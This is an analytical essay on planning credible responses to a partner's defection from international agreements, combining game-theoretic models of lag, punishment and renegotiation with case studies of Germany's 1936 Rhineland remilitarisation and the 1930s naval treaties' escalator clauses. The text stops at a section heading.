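# Planning in advance for a partner's defection from an agreement

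## When a planned response to defection is credible

Some states, companies and international bodies that sign agreements also make a contingency commitment, which means they decide in advance how they will respond if a partner defects, and tell the partner. Defection here means breaking the agreement's terms, openly or in secret, or leaving the agreement to escape them. The response may be sanctions, a return to building the weapons that a treaty had limited, or armed help for the victim of a broken ceasefire. Governments make such plans mainly in the hope of never using them. A plan prevents defection only if it is credible, which means the partner believes it because the responder will have a reason to carry it out when the time comes, or will have no choice.

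Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the problem its best-known form. While negotiators were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, Iklé (1961) asked in *After Detection* what would happen once they had detected one. He had made the same point a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), written for readers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He argued that the risk of detection will not stop a state that expects to gain more from the evasion than it loses from the consequences, even if inspectors are nearly certain to catch it.

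### What can follow a violation

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes how Iklé reviewed the possible consequences of a violation and found most of them weak. World opinion would do little, because the public forgets quickly. Economic and political sanctions would impress a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and governments would find them hard to keep up. The injured state might not want to endanger "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". Iklé also doubted that sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

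He divided the military measures into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative measure brings back the position that would have existed without the agreement, as when one side resumes testing because the other has. A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off than it would have been without the agreement, as when the injured state comes to see the violator as an aggressor, gives up on negotiated restraint and spends heavily on arms.

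Iklé argued that merely restoring the situation before a violation deters poorly, because a cheat who is caught only returns to the starting point, while one who escapes detection wins. He summed up the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment deters better, but it burdens the injured state with a bigger defence budget and a more dangerous arms competition. Iklé called this a double sacrifice and thought that a state must visibly be ready to make it. The injured state therefore often has the most reason to drop the response that would hurt the violator most.

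Sometimes rebuilding the weapons a government gave up is not an option. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts points out that it was not going to rebuild that arsenal in response to Russian violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. A government in this position has to respond by other means, such as defences, sanctions or force, and must persuade the violator that it will.

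Leaving an agreement differs legally and strategically from cheating on it. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, which sets out how a party may lawfully leave, often by giving notice and stating its reasons. Both kinds of defection occurred under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American intelligence found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the breach in 1989. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) follows the dispute up to 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

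The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the injured party to a two-sided treaty suspend or end it after a material breach. A lawful withdrawal also frees the other party from the treaty, but gives it no breach to punish. Notice of withdrawal gives that party time to prepare, which a secret violator tries to deny it. Withdrawal and violation can overlap. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty just as inspectors were pressing it over suspected violations. If a plan's trigger (the event or finding that sets the response in motion) is a proven violation, the plan may include no response to a partner who gives notice.

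### How delay rewards the defector

Game theorists usually study the temptation to defect with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose whether to comply or defect. The table lists their payoffs, with the row party's first.

| | Partner complies | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Party complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Party defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs, with their conventional letters, are T = 5 for the temptation to defect against a partner who complies, R = 3 for the reward of mutual compliance, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for the "sucker" who complies alone. If the parties meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

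Repetition changes this, because a party can now make its future compliance depend on the other's past behaviour. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to the next period's payoff compared with this period's. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the dealings will end. Suppose each party complies until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. Complying for ever is worth

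R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

Defecting brings T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A party that values the next period at half of this one, or more, will keep the agreement.

This assumes that the response arrives after a single period. Real violators often enjoy a longer run, while inspectors gather evidence and governments argue. If the defector collects T for k periods before the response bites, defection is worth T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k·P/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

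δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left-hand side is the weight that the defector gives, when it defects, to the period in which the response arrives. With the same payoffs, that weight must still be at least a half, so δ must now be at least 0.71 for a delay of two periods and 0.84 for a delay of four.

Iklé's distinction between restoration and punishment affects P, the defector's payoff once the response has begun. If the defector never valued the agreement much, restoration may leave it with 2.5, hardly less than the 3 it gave up. A punitive response might reduce its payoff to −1. The minimum δ therefore depends on which response is planned.

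| Periods before the response bites | Restoration barely hurts (P = 2.5) | Basic case (P = 1) | Punishment (P = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

A mild response after one period (0.80) deters slightly less well than a harsh one after four (0.76). Speed can largely substitute for severity, which is useful because harsher responses usually hurt the responder more.

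The political scientist James Fearon has the same result in continuous time. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, counts as one lag the time a state needs to detect a defection and the time it needs to respond. Without any lag, he observes, nobody would gain from reneging and enforcement would be no problem. Write ρ for the yearly discount rate and Δ for the lag in years. Translated into the letters used above, his condition is

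ρΔ ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)],

and with the payoffs in the first table the right-hand side is ln 2, or about 0.69. Lag and impatience enter only as a product, so halving the lag makes up for doubling the discount rate. A state that discounted the future at 5% a year would be deterred by a response nearly fourteen years off. Few people would want to rely on that. A leader who may lose office soon, or who doubts that the agreement will last anyway, has a much higher effective rate, and at 50% a year the tolerable lag shrinks to about seventeen months. The formula also takes for granted that the defector's advantage stays the same size and that the other side can still answer at the end of the lag. A defection that ends the game, which is the fear behind proposed AI agreements between states, breaks that assumption.

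Lopsided agreements are harder to enforce. Suppose an agreement's benefits total 1 a year, a lone defector gets 1.5 a year, and mutual defection costs each side 0.5 a year. If the two sides split the benefits evenly, ρΔ can be as high as 0.69 under Fearon's condition. If one side takes 0.8 and leaves the other 0.2, the limit falls to 0.43, because the side with the smaller share has less to lose by reneging.

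Strong enforcement makes an agreement harder to negotiate. In Fearon's model, two states must settle on one of two deals before they start to comply, and each holds out for the deal it prefers. If they care a lot about the future, both hold out longer, because the better deal is worth more to each and waiting matters less to them. Halving the discount rate doubles the expected delay. States that expect no deal to be enforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously. The agreements in the historical record are therefore mostly those whose makers thought they could enforce them.

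### Whether the responder will respond

So far we have assumed that players retaliate as planned. In the 1960s, the German economist Reinhard Selten asked whether a player would do what its plan requires. Under his test, subgame perfection, each player's plan must be its best choice from every point the game could reach, including points the plan is meant to prevent. A threat fails the test if the player would rather not carry it out when the time comes.

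Permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma is credible. Once each side expects the other to defect forever, complying alone brings 0 and defecting brings 1, so neither needs special resolve to stop complying. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treats this kind of response as the main thing holding an arms-control agreement together, since each side knows that the other will show restraint only if it does too. He saw this at work in the nuclear test moratorium of the time, which the powers kept without a signed text, each likely to resume testing if the other did. Such responses are believable because the side carrying them out gives up little by doing so, but in most cases they only restore the situation that existed before the agreement.

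Sanctions, blockades and military action are different because they also hurt the responder. Selten showed in 1978 why threats of this kind may not be credible, using what he called the chain-store paradox. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 there. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, and both earn 2, or start a price war, and both earn 0. The chain's only reason to fight is to deter later rivals. In the twentieth town there are none left to deter, so the chain will share, and the twentieth rival knows it. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every rival enters and the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic but said that he would still fight the early entrants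 himself to deter the rest, which is why he called it a paradox.

A responder's own calculation is easy to write down. Let the response cost c now. With probability r it succeeds and restores a benefit worth b in every period from the next one on. Responding is worthwhile if

δrb/(1 − δ) ≥ c.

Suppose c = 4, b = 1 and δ = 0.9. With an even chance of success (r = 0.5), the response is worth 4.5, which is more than c, so a rational responder acts. At r = 0.4 it is worth only 3.6, so the responder does not act. The threshold is a success rate of about 44%. A less patient responder needs better odds, and at δ = 0.8 the response breaks even only if success is certain.

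A potential violator can make the same calculation and try to change the result. Iklé warned that a nation would not be deterred if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Each of these lowers r or raises c. In the example, convincing the responder that its chance is 40% instead of 50% is enough to make the violation safe.

The benefit b depends on who is responding. A guarantor, a state that promises to act even though it may not be the direct victim, often has little at stake in a breach. With b = 0.3, even certain success would be worth only 2.7, less than the cost of 4. Roberts saw this pattern in the 1990s, when Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq. Treaties with many members have more potential enforcers, but most of them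 would prefer that another member act.

### The pull towards forgiveness

Even a response that passes Selten's test may fail if the parties can renegotiate after a defection. Permanent retaliation gives each side 1 per period, while agreeing to start again would give each 3. Both gain from forgiving, so they may well do it. A party that foresees this expects 5 from defecting now and 3 in every later period, which is better than 3 throughout, so the threat no longer deters it. Iklé's remark about "more promising" long-term policies describes this temptation to forgive from the victim's side.

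In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied which plans remain credible when the parties can renegotiate after a defection. They called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the parties never reach a point in it where both would rather switch to another part of the same plan. Permanent retaliation fails this test because both would rather return to mutual compliance. A punishment that benefits the injured party can pass, since that party may not want to end it early.

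Suppose a defector must comply for one period while the injured party defects, after which both comply again. The injured party gets 5 in the penance period, so it has no reason to waive the penance for the usual 3. The defector gets 0 but will accept this if refusing only restarts the penance and, with the payoffs used here, δ is at least 1/3. Deterring the original defection requires a δ of at least 2/3. This is higher than the 0.5 needed under permanent retaliation, so the parties must be more patient, but the injured party wants to carry out the punishment.

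In practice, the penance could be compensation, extra inspections at the violator's expense or a period of one-sided restraint. The defector has to accept it, though, and may refuse if it has gained a strong position. The result also assumes two parties with known payoffs who can both see what happened. Still, it suggests that a plan should specify how the violator can return to the agreement and what penance it must accept. Otherwise, the parties will settle the penance after the defection, when the injured side is most tempted to ask for nothing.

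### Ways of gaining credibility

A responder that foresees it will hesitate can try to change its future situation, or at least convince the partner that it will not hesitate. Announcing resolve achieves little, because a government that would never accept the loss of 4 has reason to make the same announcement as one that would. Fearon (1995) argues more generally that states close to war know more than their rivals about their own resolve and have reason to misrepresent it.

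In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a party can make its threatened response credible by giving up the choice not to carry it out. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire has to expect a fight. Governments can partly achieve this with a response that takes effect automatically unless someone acts to stop it. Hesitation, disagreement and inertia then make the response more likely. Schelling also described delegating the decision to somebody with different motives, such as a commander known to be eager to fight or a body whose only task is enforcement, so that the violator can no longer count on the government's reluctance.

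Both methods have drawbacks. A party that gives up the choice of whether to respond cannot hold back after a false alarm. Two parties may also commit themselves to conflicting responses, as the Iran nuclear deal illustrated. And few governments can make a commitment irreversible. A parliament can repeal an automatic sanction and a president can dismiss a commander, so in most cases these devices only delay and embarrass anyone who wants to back out. That can be enough to make a response credible when carrying it out would be only slightly worse than backing out.

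Fearon distinguished two types of costly signals in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to act, for instance by making a public promise. A leader sinks costs by spending something up front that can't be recovered whatever happens later. In the example with r = 0.4, responding leaves the responder 0.4 worse off than doing nothing. A penalty for inaction greater than 0.4 makes responding the better choice, so tying hands changes what the responder will do. Money already spent does not change the later choice. If it persuades the partner, it does so because a bluffing government would not have thought the bluff worth so much.

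Fearon found that leaders in his model do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war, because a leader who has promised in public cannot easily back down if the other side stands firm. Many real preparations combine the two types. Troops sent to a border cost money at once and also make later action cheaper. If preparation lowers c from 4 to 3.5, the response worth 3.6 becomes rational. Readiness, the capacity to resume a limited activity soon after an agreement fails, works the same way and also shortens the lag.

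Reputation can resolve Selten's paradox. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that an ordinary chain store gains by fighting early entrants if rivals think there is even a slight chance that it enjoys price wars. Each fight strengthens their suspicion that it does. This gain shrinks as fewer towns remain. For a state, the benefit of responding to a defection likewise includes preventing future violations by that partner and by others who are watching.

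Scholars disagree about how much governments judge each other by past conduct. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how leaders assessed their opponents in the crises before the Second World War and over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that they considered present power and interests and gave little weight to past conduct. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that states which had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Both findings may be right, since challengers may choose whom to test partly by reputation and then, once in a crisis, judge the opponent by its military strength. Reputation probably helps a responder a little, but it cannot replace the means to carry out the response.

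Domestic politics is the most studied way for leaders to commit themselves to carrying out a threat. Fearon argued in 1994 that voters punish a leader who makes a public threat and backs down, and that these audience costs make a democracy's threats more believable. Michael Tomz tested part of this argument in survey experiments published in 2007. Americans disapproved more of a hypothetical president who threatened force and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start.

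Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found little evidence of them. Their article, *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), gives several reasons. Leaders think unambiguous commitments are imprudent and leave themselves room to change course. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said, and they mind a loss of national honour whether or not anyone made a threat. Authoritarian opponents do not seem to interpret democratic politics as the theory assumes. The audience costs that Snyder and Borghard did find were a secondary influence, in cases where the public was already hawkish.

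Defenders of the theory replied that the historical record is the wrong place to look for evidence. Kenneth Schultz had argued since 2001 that leaders who would be punished severely for an empty threat avoid making one, so the punishment is seldom seen even when the prospect of it shapes behaviour. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Later experiments have complicated Tomz's result. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that a president who cites new information when backing down loses much less approval. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) found that part of the public's disapproval was for threatening force at all, not for inconsistency.

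For contingency commitments, the most damaging part of the criticism is Snyder and Borghard's observation that leaders prefer ambiguity to announcing a precise trigger and response, which would tie their hands. A government that does announce a precise plan therefore gives its partner some evidence that it will follow through. If it promises only "serious consequences", it can still back out, and audiences will have little to hold it to.

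### What to ask of any plan

Researchers at the National Institute for Public Policy asked the same twelve questions about each of four compliance disputes, from Germany after the First World War to North Korea. Five questions cover most of what the theory above implies.

Where evidence of a violation is uncertain, as it would be along a ceasefire line in Ukraine, whether there is any response can depend on who judges that evidence. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and says later American accusations also met with doubt. He adds that partners may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Clear terms can help.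 Schelling observed that tacit limits hold best when they follow obvious lines, such as no tests at all, and erode when they depend on matters of degree.

**How quickly does the response take effect?** The lag runs from the first act of defection until the defector feels the loss, so it includes the time needed to detect the defection, argue about it, decide what to do and let the measure work. Sanctions that a council adopts in a week may take two years to hurt the defector.

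A planned response to defection is more credible if it takes effect automatically unless a majority votes to stop it, because the violator then has to win over a majority. If a majority must vote for the response, the violator needs only a few reluctant members on its side.

The credibility of a planned response depends partly on what the responder would lose by carrying it out. The test compares δrb/(1 − δ) with that loss, c, as of the day after the violation, and applies separately to each party whose help the plan needs. A coalition may pass the test as a whole while the one member that controls the port, the airbase or the veto fails it.

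A defector has no reason to return to compliance if nothing it does will lift the punishment. But if the punishment lifts as soon as the defector asks, it had little reason to comply in the first place. Farrell and Maskin's penance is a middle option, in which the punishment lifts once the defector has done enough to make amends, and somebody has to decide when that is.

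## Germany's move into the Rhineland, 1936

On 7 March 1936, Adolf Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of western Germany that his country had twice agreed to keep free of soldiers. Britain and Italy had promised in writing to help France and Belgium if this happened. They did not help, and France did not act without them. Hitler announced the breach himself the same day, so the case is almost entirely about Iklé's question of what happens after detection.

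### What the guarantors had promised

After the First World War, France wanted to separate the Rhineland from Germany. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, reminded the House of Commons in 1936 that France had given up this demand in exchange for a fifteen-year occupation of the area, its permanent demilitarisation, and a promise of protection from Britain and the United States (Hansard, 1936). The United States never ratified its promise, and the British one lapsed with it. The occupying troops left early, in 1930, so only the demilitarised zone remained. The zone covered all German territory west of the Rhine and a strip fifty kilometres wide to the east. Articles 42 and 43 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications there.

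The zone left western Germany open to the French army. This also gave Poland and Czechoslovakia some protection, because attacking either would expose Germany to a French invasion. France signed separate guarantee treaties with both countries in 1925, as the history *Locarno 1925* describes.

In October 1925 Germany, France, Belgium, Britain and Italy negotiated a further treaty at Locarno, in Switzerland. Germany had proposed that it cover the demilitarised Rhineland. Eden thought the reason was obvious, since French troops had recently occupied the Ruhr and a British guarantee would protect Germany too. Hitler had reaffirmed Locarno as a treaty that Germany signed freely, unlike Versailles, which he could call a dictated peace.

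The Foreign Office's *Treaty of Mutual Guarantee* (1926) prints the terms in English and French. In Article 1 the five states "collectively and severally" guaranteed Germany's western frontiers and the demilitarised zone. Article 4 set out two procedures for a breach.

| | Alleged breach | Flagrant breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Who judges** | The Council of the League of Nations | Each guarantor for itself |
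| **What they must find** | That a breach has occurred | That it is an unprovoked act of aggression, and that troops gathering in the zone, hostilities or a frontier crossing make immediate action necessary |
| **When help is due** | Immediately after the Council's finding | Immediately, before the Council reports |

The English wording is unclear about who judges whether a breach is flagrant, because "the said Power" could mean either the victim or the guarantor. The French text calls the victim a *partie* and the guarantors *Puissances*, and it requires the *Puissance* to be satisfied that the breach is flagrant. France therefore could not oblige Britain to help simply by calling a breach flagrant.

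An open breach did not guarantee an immediate response either. Germany could march into the zone in full view, and a guarantor could still conclude that the troops were not attacking anyone and that it did not have to act that day. When the terms were new, Time magazine gave a "rush" upon the Rhineland as its example of a flagrant act, which suggests an army crossing the zone to get somewhere else.

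France's own right to use force depended on the same conditions. Article 2 allowed it to resist a flagrant breach of the zone. If the breach was not flagrant and the League had not authorised action, a French advance would itself violate the treaty, and Britain's guarantee would then, on paper, protect Germany.

No party could leave the Locarno treaty by giving notice. Under Article 8, the treaty could end only a year after two-thirds of the League Council decided that the League gave enough protection without it. The treaty did not specify what kind of help a guarantor had to send, or how much.

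On 12 February 1936, less than a month before the move, a member of Parliament asked Eden to confirm that Britain would keep rigidly to its duty if there were a flagrant breach. The United Press Association's *Great Britain's Pledge* reported the exchange under a headline stating that Eden had reiterated the pledge.

### The move and the offers

German infantry and artillery began entering the zone at dawn on 7 March. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1955) puts the force at nineteen infantry and thirteen artillery battalions, about 35,000 men, by 9 March. Only three battalions crossed to the west bank of the Rhine, and the German command forbade its troops to enter a strip about eight miles deep along the French and Belgian borders. The article calls the size an excellent choice because the force was too small to threaten France but too large for France to expel without considerable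 effort and some risk of war. Konstantin von Neurath, the German foreign minister, had advised sending a small force so that the move would not count as flagrant. After the move, the army absorbed some 30,000 armed police and other paramilitary units already in the area, and within a few weeks it had about 100,000 men there.

France had just ratified a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union, and Germany made the legal argument that this pact was aimed at Germany and had destroyed the Locarno treaty. *Locarno A Collection Of Documents* gives a broader version of the German case, in which the demilitarised zone should have led to general European disarmament but Germany's neighbours had armed instead.

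Eden had good answers to Germany's argument about the Franco-Soviet pact. Article 3 of Locarno required the parties to take such disputes to a court or a conciliation commission, and France was willing to go to the court at The Hague, but Germany decided the question for itself. Belgium had signed nothing with the Soviet Union, yet more than half of the zone lay along the Belgian border.

The German memorandum also contained peace proposals, which Eden summarised for the Commons on 9 March, as Hansard records. Germany offered new demilitarised zones on both sides of its western frontiers, 25-year non-aggression pacts with France and Belgium, an air pact, similar agreements with its eastern neighbours, and a return to the League. Britain wanted some of this. Eden had proposed talks on an air pact to the German ambassador the day before the memorandum arrived, and the ambassador now told him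 that the offer to return to the League was largely meant to meet British wishes. If Britain responded with force, it would close off the settlement it had just asked for.

### France between protest and mobilisation

The French cabinet met while Hitler was still speaking to the German parliament. By that evening the government had decided not to act alone and to appeal to the League Council. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, it chose the procedure for alleged breaches, although Eden had told the French and German ambassadors that the breach was "most flagrant".

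The army had given ministers few options because it was built to defend the frontier and to fight a long war with reservists. Its one intermediate step was the *couverture*, which *The First Capitulation* (Parker, 1956) describes as the last stage of readiness before general mobilisation. Its troops held the frontier while the rest of the army assembled. Planners kept them for defence because using them to attack would have made a later general mobilisation harder. On 9 March General Maurice Gamelin, the army's chief, told his senior commanders to stand ready. In his memoirs he makes it sound as if action was imminent, but a general who was in the room remembered a gloomy account of what the army could do.

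According to Time's *Good Grey General*, Gamelin told the prime minister, Albert Sarraut, that he could drive the Germans out but would not start without general mobilisation. That meant calling up reservists across the country at a cost of about 30 million francs a day, during a run on the franc and shortly before an election. The war minister, General Louis Maurin, also advised full mobilisation or nothing. French intelligence overestimated the German force, which made full mobilisation look even more necessary.

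Individual ministers still mattered. Jean Zay, who served in the government, later wrote that every minister he had seen take a firm view on a matter within his own department had carried the cabinet, but that on this occasion the foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, "proposed nothing". Parker thinks that Sarraut and a less timid Flandin could probably have secured a firm decision. This is plausible, but they would have been asking their colleagues to begin a national mobilisation because German soldiers had moved within Germany.

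France drew up a graduated plan of sorts only after the breach. When the Locarno powers met in Paris on 10 March, the French wanted the German troops out, if necessary by "progressive pressure", beginning with financial and economic sanctions. Each step needed partners who had not agreed in advance to any such measures. On 12 March, Britain and Italy, which was itself under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia, both refused.

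### How Britain read its duty

Eden had set out the British position in a private memorandum on 8 March, extracts of which appear in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*. He wrote that Britain must discourage any French military action and ought to resist an economic boycott. Nobody should demand that Germany leave unless they were prepared to enforce the demand with troops. The League Council could find Germany in breach, but only on the understanding that no French attack and no request for British arms would follow. He also regretted that Hitler had taken by force something Britain had hoped to trade in a general settlement.

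Eden knew his legal position was weak. France "can always hold us to our Locarno obligations", he wrote, and could call on Britain to help turn the Germans out. He relied on France not wanting to do so, which Flandin had already told him. By declaring early that it would not act alone, France gave up its best means of forcing Britain either to honour its guarantee or to break it openly.

Eden publicly narrowed Britain's Locarno promise but did not withdraw it. On 9 March he told the Commons that Britain would feel bound in honour to help France or Belgium if Germany attacked either country while governments were considering the new situation. His statement left out Locarno's provision that a breach of the demilitarised zone could itself be a reason for help.

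The League Council met in London and, on 19 March, found that Germany had broken its obligations. Only the German representative dissented, as Eden told the Commons in a later speech in Hansard. Under the slower of Article 4's two procedures, this finding should have brought immediate assistance. In his speech of 26 March in Hansard, Eden read the relevant paragraphs to the Commons and insisted that Britain was a guarantor and not an arbiter. He said he would not be the first Foreign Secretary to break a promise that Britain had signed. He then cited Article 7, which preserved the League's duty to safeguard peace, as a reason to seek conciliation.

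Britain and its partners asked Germany to take the dispute over the Soviet pact to The Hague, stop fortifying the zone, and temporarily accept an international force there. Eden stressed that these were proposals, not an ultimatum. He also described a draft letter to be sent to France and Belgium if the talks failed, promising help with any measures "jointly decided upon". He admitted that the word "jointly" mattered considerably to Britain, which could now block any measure it disliked. France and Belgium did get limited staff talks with the British. Germany drew out the negotiations until they lapsed, and its troops stayed.

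Faster judgement would not have helped much, because Britain, as guarantor, had decided within a day that it did not want to act on any judgement. The distinction between flagrant and alleged breaches is usually blamed for the failure to act, and it did cause delay, but the Council reached a clear finding in only twelve days and still nothing happened. In the terms of the earlier calculation, Britain would have gained little from restoring the zone, and the burden of doing so would have been heavy. Its chiefs of staff could offer two poorly equipped divisions after three weeks of preparation.

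### Salami tactics

Salami tactics are a way of defeating a threat by taking what one wants in slices, each too small to justify the threatened response. Schelling's example, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), is a child told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and a parent with only one punishment never sees a step serious enough to justify using it.

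The arithmetic of the previous section shows why this works. A response that cost 4 was worth 4.5 to the responder if it had an even chance of saving a benefit of 1 per period. Suppose that the other side takes the same benefit in five slices of 0.2. The same response to one slice is worth only 0.9, so a responder that considers each slice separately never acts and eventually loses the whole benefit. Now suppose that the responder also has a smaller measure that costs 0.5 and succeeds three times in ten. Using it against one slice is worth 0.54, which is more than it costs, so the responder has reason to use it, and it protects the agreement better than a stronger measure that goes unused.

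A far-sighted responder would count the slices still to come. If stopping the first slice also saved the other four, acting would be worth the full 4.5. But ignoring the time between slices, the responder would need to be about 86% sure that more would follow before the large response was worthwhile. The mover therefore gains a lot by persuading the responder that this slice is the last, and the peace offers of 7 March were suited to that purpose. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1936) reported that the French, at least, were convinced that more accomplished facts would follow unless somebody took a firm stand. Eden told the Commons he saw no threat of hostilities. In private, he expected Hitler to repudiate any treaty once it became inconvenient and Germany was strong enough, but he still wanted a settlement.

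Real slices also differ from those in the example because losing one can make the next harder to defend. With troops in the Rhineland, Germany could fortify its western border, and Parker estimates that it could also assemble an attacking army about a hundred miles further forward. Belgium returned to neutrality that October. When Germany threatened Czechoslovakia in 1938, France would have had to attack through a defended frontier to help its ally.

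The missing middle option had to be less burdensome than mobilisation but still hurt Germany. Eden's memorandum names candidates among the steps he wanted to prevent, including a financial and economic boycott and a French reoccupation of the Saar, a German coal district on the border that had been under League administration until 1935. A third possibility was a limited advance by professional troops, but France had no force organised for it. On 7 March, none of these options was ready, with an agreed trigger and partners already committed. The plan for a ceasefire in Ukraine is meant to set out such steps in advance.

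### Could France have succeeded?

Many writers after the war called March 1936 the last chance to stop Hitler with few losses. The U.S. Naval Institute article puts most of the blame on France and counts nearly two and a half million soldiers for France and its allies, against less than half a million for Germany, Austria and Hungary. This five-to-one advantage is misleading because more than half of the allied soldiers belonged to the Red Army, which had no common border with Germany. Without them the ratio falls to a little over two to one, and most of the other allies were hundreds of miles from the Rhine. The count of German soldiers is also doubtful, since Parker puts the German army alone at 800,000 men in the autumn of 1935, many of them poorly trained.

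A better argument is that France already had about 100,000 men close to the German frontier, facing three battalions west of the Rhine. Parker concludes that a large attack by the *couverture*, the French covering army, would probably have succeeded because Germany had no trained reserves, and that the disruption to later mobilisation would not have mattered. He quotes General Alfred Jodl, who told the Nuremberg tribunal that the covering army alone "could have blown us to pieces". Jodl was on trial for planning aggressive war and had every reason to describe the German force as harmless, but the troop numbers support him on this point.

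Schuker (1986), in *France and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936*, uses French records to argue that military advice and the financial crisis restrained the French government more than any failure of nerve. Watt (1956), in *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, contrasts the later view of the event as a turning point with the very different view people held at the time. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat but believed the balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour, so they tried to delay the war they expected until rearmament had caught up. If so, Britain's refusal followed from its belief that the response would probably fail, whether or not that belief was correct.

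It is harder to know whether Germany would have withdrawn. Hitler's war minister, Werner von Blomberg, lost his nerve when he heard that French troops were gathering at the border, and urged him to pull out. Hitler wavered, but Neurath persuaded him to wait and see whether the French crossed. After the war General Heinz Guderian told French officers that French intervention would have finished Hitler, but he, like Jodl, was speaking to the victors.

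Contrary to the familiar story, Lemay (2006) argues in *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936* that the German army's leaders had wanted the operation since late 1933, and that the army never had orders to evacuate the Rhineland if France reacted strongly. This undermines the idea that one French patrol would have made the Germans withdraw and that the generals would then have overthrown Hitler. It does not show whether the troops could have held the west bank of the Rhine, or what Hitler would have ordered after a first defeat.

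The evidence therefore suggests that France could have retaken the land west of the Rhine, probably after some fighting, with no guarantee that the fighting would end there. Germany's leaders had better grounds for confidence about what France would do. In January Neurath had received a report from Paris in which a politician close to the previous prime minister said that France would not respond to a remilitarisation. Neurath kept the report from Hitler but assured him throughout the crisis that the French would not move.

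## The naval treaties that allowed matching, 1930–1938

Eighteen days after German troops entered the Rhineland, Anthony Eden signed a treaty that dealt with defection very differently. The London naval treaty of 25 March 1936 limited the size of warships but allowed the parties to exceed the limits if an outside power did. Diplomats called this kind of term an escalator clause. It lets the other parties build what they think they need, without requiring them to attack, boycott or even condemn the defector. In Iklé's terms, this is a restorative measure, a kind he thought deterred poorly.

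### The limits and the clause of 1930

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had agreed in Washington in 1922 that no new capital ship, meaning a battleship or battlecruiser, would exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches in calibre. They also fixed total tonnages, with 525,000 each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. Many Japanese officers resented this 5:5:3 ratio.

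The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, extended the totals to smaller ships. The United States could have 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400, and each could have 52,700 tons of submarines. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty. According to the New Zealand Herald's *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936), the other three added the escalator clause as an afterthought, mainly because a Franco-Italian race in the Mediterranean would have threatened Britain.

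Article 21 let a party exceed its limits if its security was "in the opinion of that Party materially affected by new construction" by a power outside the three. The party had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which class of ship and why. It could then build at once, without proving its case or getting approval from a court or council, and each of the others could make a "proportionate increase" in the same class. The drafters left some of the clause vague. The US Secretary of the Navy thought that the United States could answer another party's extra light cruisers with heavy ones, but one of his own admirals disagreed.

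The clause dealt with building by outsiders, not cheating by one of the three, so it could apply to Japan's building only once Japan had left.

### Japan gives notice

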